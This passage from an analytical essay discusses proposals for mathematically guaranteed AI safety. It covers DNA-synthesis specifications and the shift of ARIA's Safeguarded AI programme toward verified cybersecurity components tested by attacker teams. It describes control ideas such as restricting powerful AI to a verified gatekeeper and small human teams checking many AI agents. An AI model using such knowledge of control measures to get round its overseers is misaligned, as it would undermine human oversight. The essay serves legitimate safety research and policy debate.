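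The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. The complaint about the two domains is much harder to answer, because a proof about an electricity grid doesn't make a chatbot safer. Ammann's best response, though indirect, is that many narrow guarantees could add up, and that a dangerous AI system can do less damage if the grid, the water supply and the computers that run them are hard to attack.

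Dickson doubts that help from AI will come in time. He accepts that AI is getting better at proofs, but argues that modelling and specification come first, and that an AI system able to do both well might already be too dangerous. Ammann expects narrow AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, propose edits and generate surprising counterexamples, while people audit the result. Tools such as TiCoder already do something similar for short programs when the user knows the right answer.

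### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Laboratories use custom DNA made by machines, and somebody could misuse one of these machines to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds responded that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson thought predicting a virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule.

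The dispute is partly about what the machine would have to prove. At least four different properties have come up:

- The sequence is harmless to people. This is close to the intent, and nobody knows how to specify or prove it.
- The sequence can't produce a virus that gets into human cells. Ammann suggests this one. It needs a model of how a virus's proteins interact with the surface of a cell, which is a vast simplification of a body, though she says it is still beyond current capabilities.
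- The sequence isn't one of certain known pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues list this among the easy early targets.
- The sequence is on an approved list. In a long comment under Ammann's post, a writer who is evidently Omohundro says that this is what he and Tegmark had in mind, with a biosafety board in charge of the list.

The comment is hard to square with the 2023 paper, which also says that AI systems would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". But it does make the proposal feasible. If W is the approved list, the specification is

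∀s: makes(s) → s ∈ W

and a machine can check it by looking s up. The proof contains no biology at all. The board has to supply the biology and the judgement about acceptable risk, and the proof is equally valid if the board makes a mistake.

A ban on known pathogens doesn't cover new ones. An approved list stops the machine from making anything new, even if harmless, until the board has reviewed it. Ammann's test would reject some useful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells, and it doesn't cover substances that harm people without infecting them. To allow useful sequences, she proposes preparing an antibody against each potential threat and rejecting only those for which none can be found.

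Hatfield-Dodds is right that proving harmlessness is far out of reach, but proving a much weaker property would still make misuse harder, as Omohundro argues. No one can get a verified machine to make an exception, and outsiders can examine the list. Whether that is enough depends on how good the list is and whether people can still buy unverified machines.

### How ARIA's programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as the first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme would have three parts, which would develop the mathematical tools, the AI systems to use them, and the applications.

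The applications were mostly physical systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine teams. One wanted AI agents to coordinate millions of car batteries and heat pumps on the British electricity grid. It planned to develop "rigorous safety specifications" because grid operators wouldn't adopt the technology without guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that another team, working on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its models. Such interviews are a sensible way to find out what a specification should contain.

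In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme meant to develop specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have most of the abilities the programme had planned to fund, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's tools. It later dropped the planned second phase for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, and Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director.

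The new targets need far less judgement about values. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis for ARIA's programme, published in May 2026, cites the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of an international agreement on gatekeepers as reasons for the change, rather than the difficulty of writing specifications. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether specifications for physical systems were proving too hard. It also means that the programme will not soon test this on the scale it first planned.

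ARIA's cybersecurity call provides £20 million for three to six teams that build verified components and one that attacks them. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in use. Each cycle therefore gives the builders six weeks to build and verify, the attackers one week to break the result, and the builders a final week to study the attackers' report and choose their next target with ARIA. The attackers needn't respect the specification, so they can find attacks that its writers never considered. This way of validating a specification suits security well because everyone can recognise a successful break-in.

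An earlier American project called HACMS gives some reason for optimism, because its verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But ARIA's call excludes attacks that trick people, exploit faulty configuration, tamper with suppliers or measure physical side effects of a computation. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

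The second thesis gives specifications much more prominence. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that let people and AI systems write specifications together, moving between informal intent and formal text. Other tools are meant to help people articulate goals they know only tacitly or that several groups each hold in part, and audit specifications by examining edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme aims to let a small human team direct and check the work of a much larger group of AI agents. If the agents produce specifications faster than people can think about them, the audit could become the weakest part of the process, and the studies of temporal logic suggest that people would feel confident anyway.

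A separate strand of work concerns whose preferences the specifications should reflect. Ammann wants methods that let affected groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and bargaining rules for combining their answers when information is incomplete. If this succeeded, the specifications would be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That standard resembles the idealised deliberation behind coherent extrapolated volition, and no verifier can check whether a specification meets it. It matters much more for a grid operator deciding whose heating to turn down on a cold evening than for a firewall, whose users already agree that intruders should stay out.
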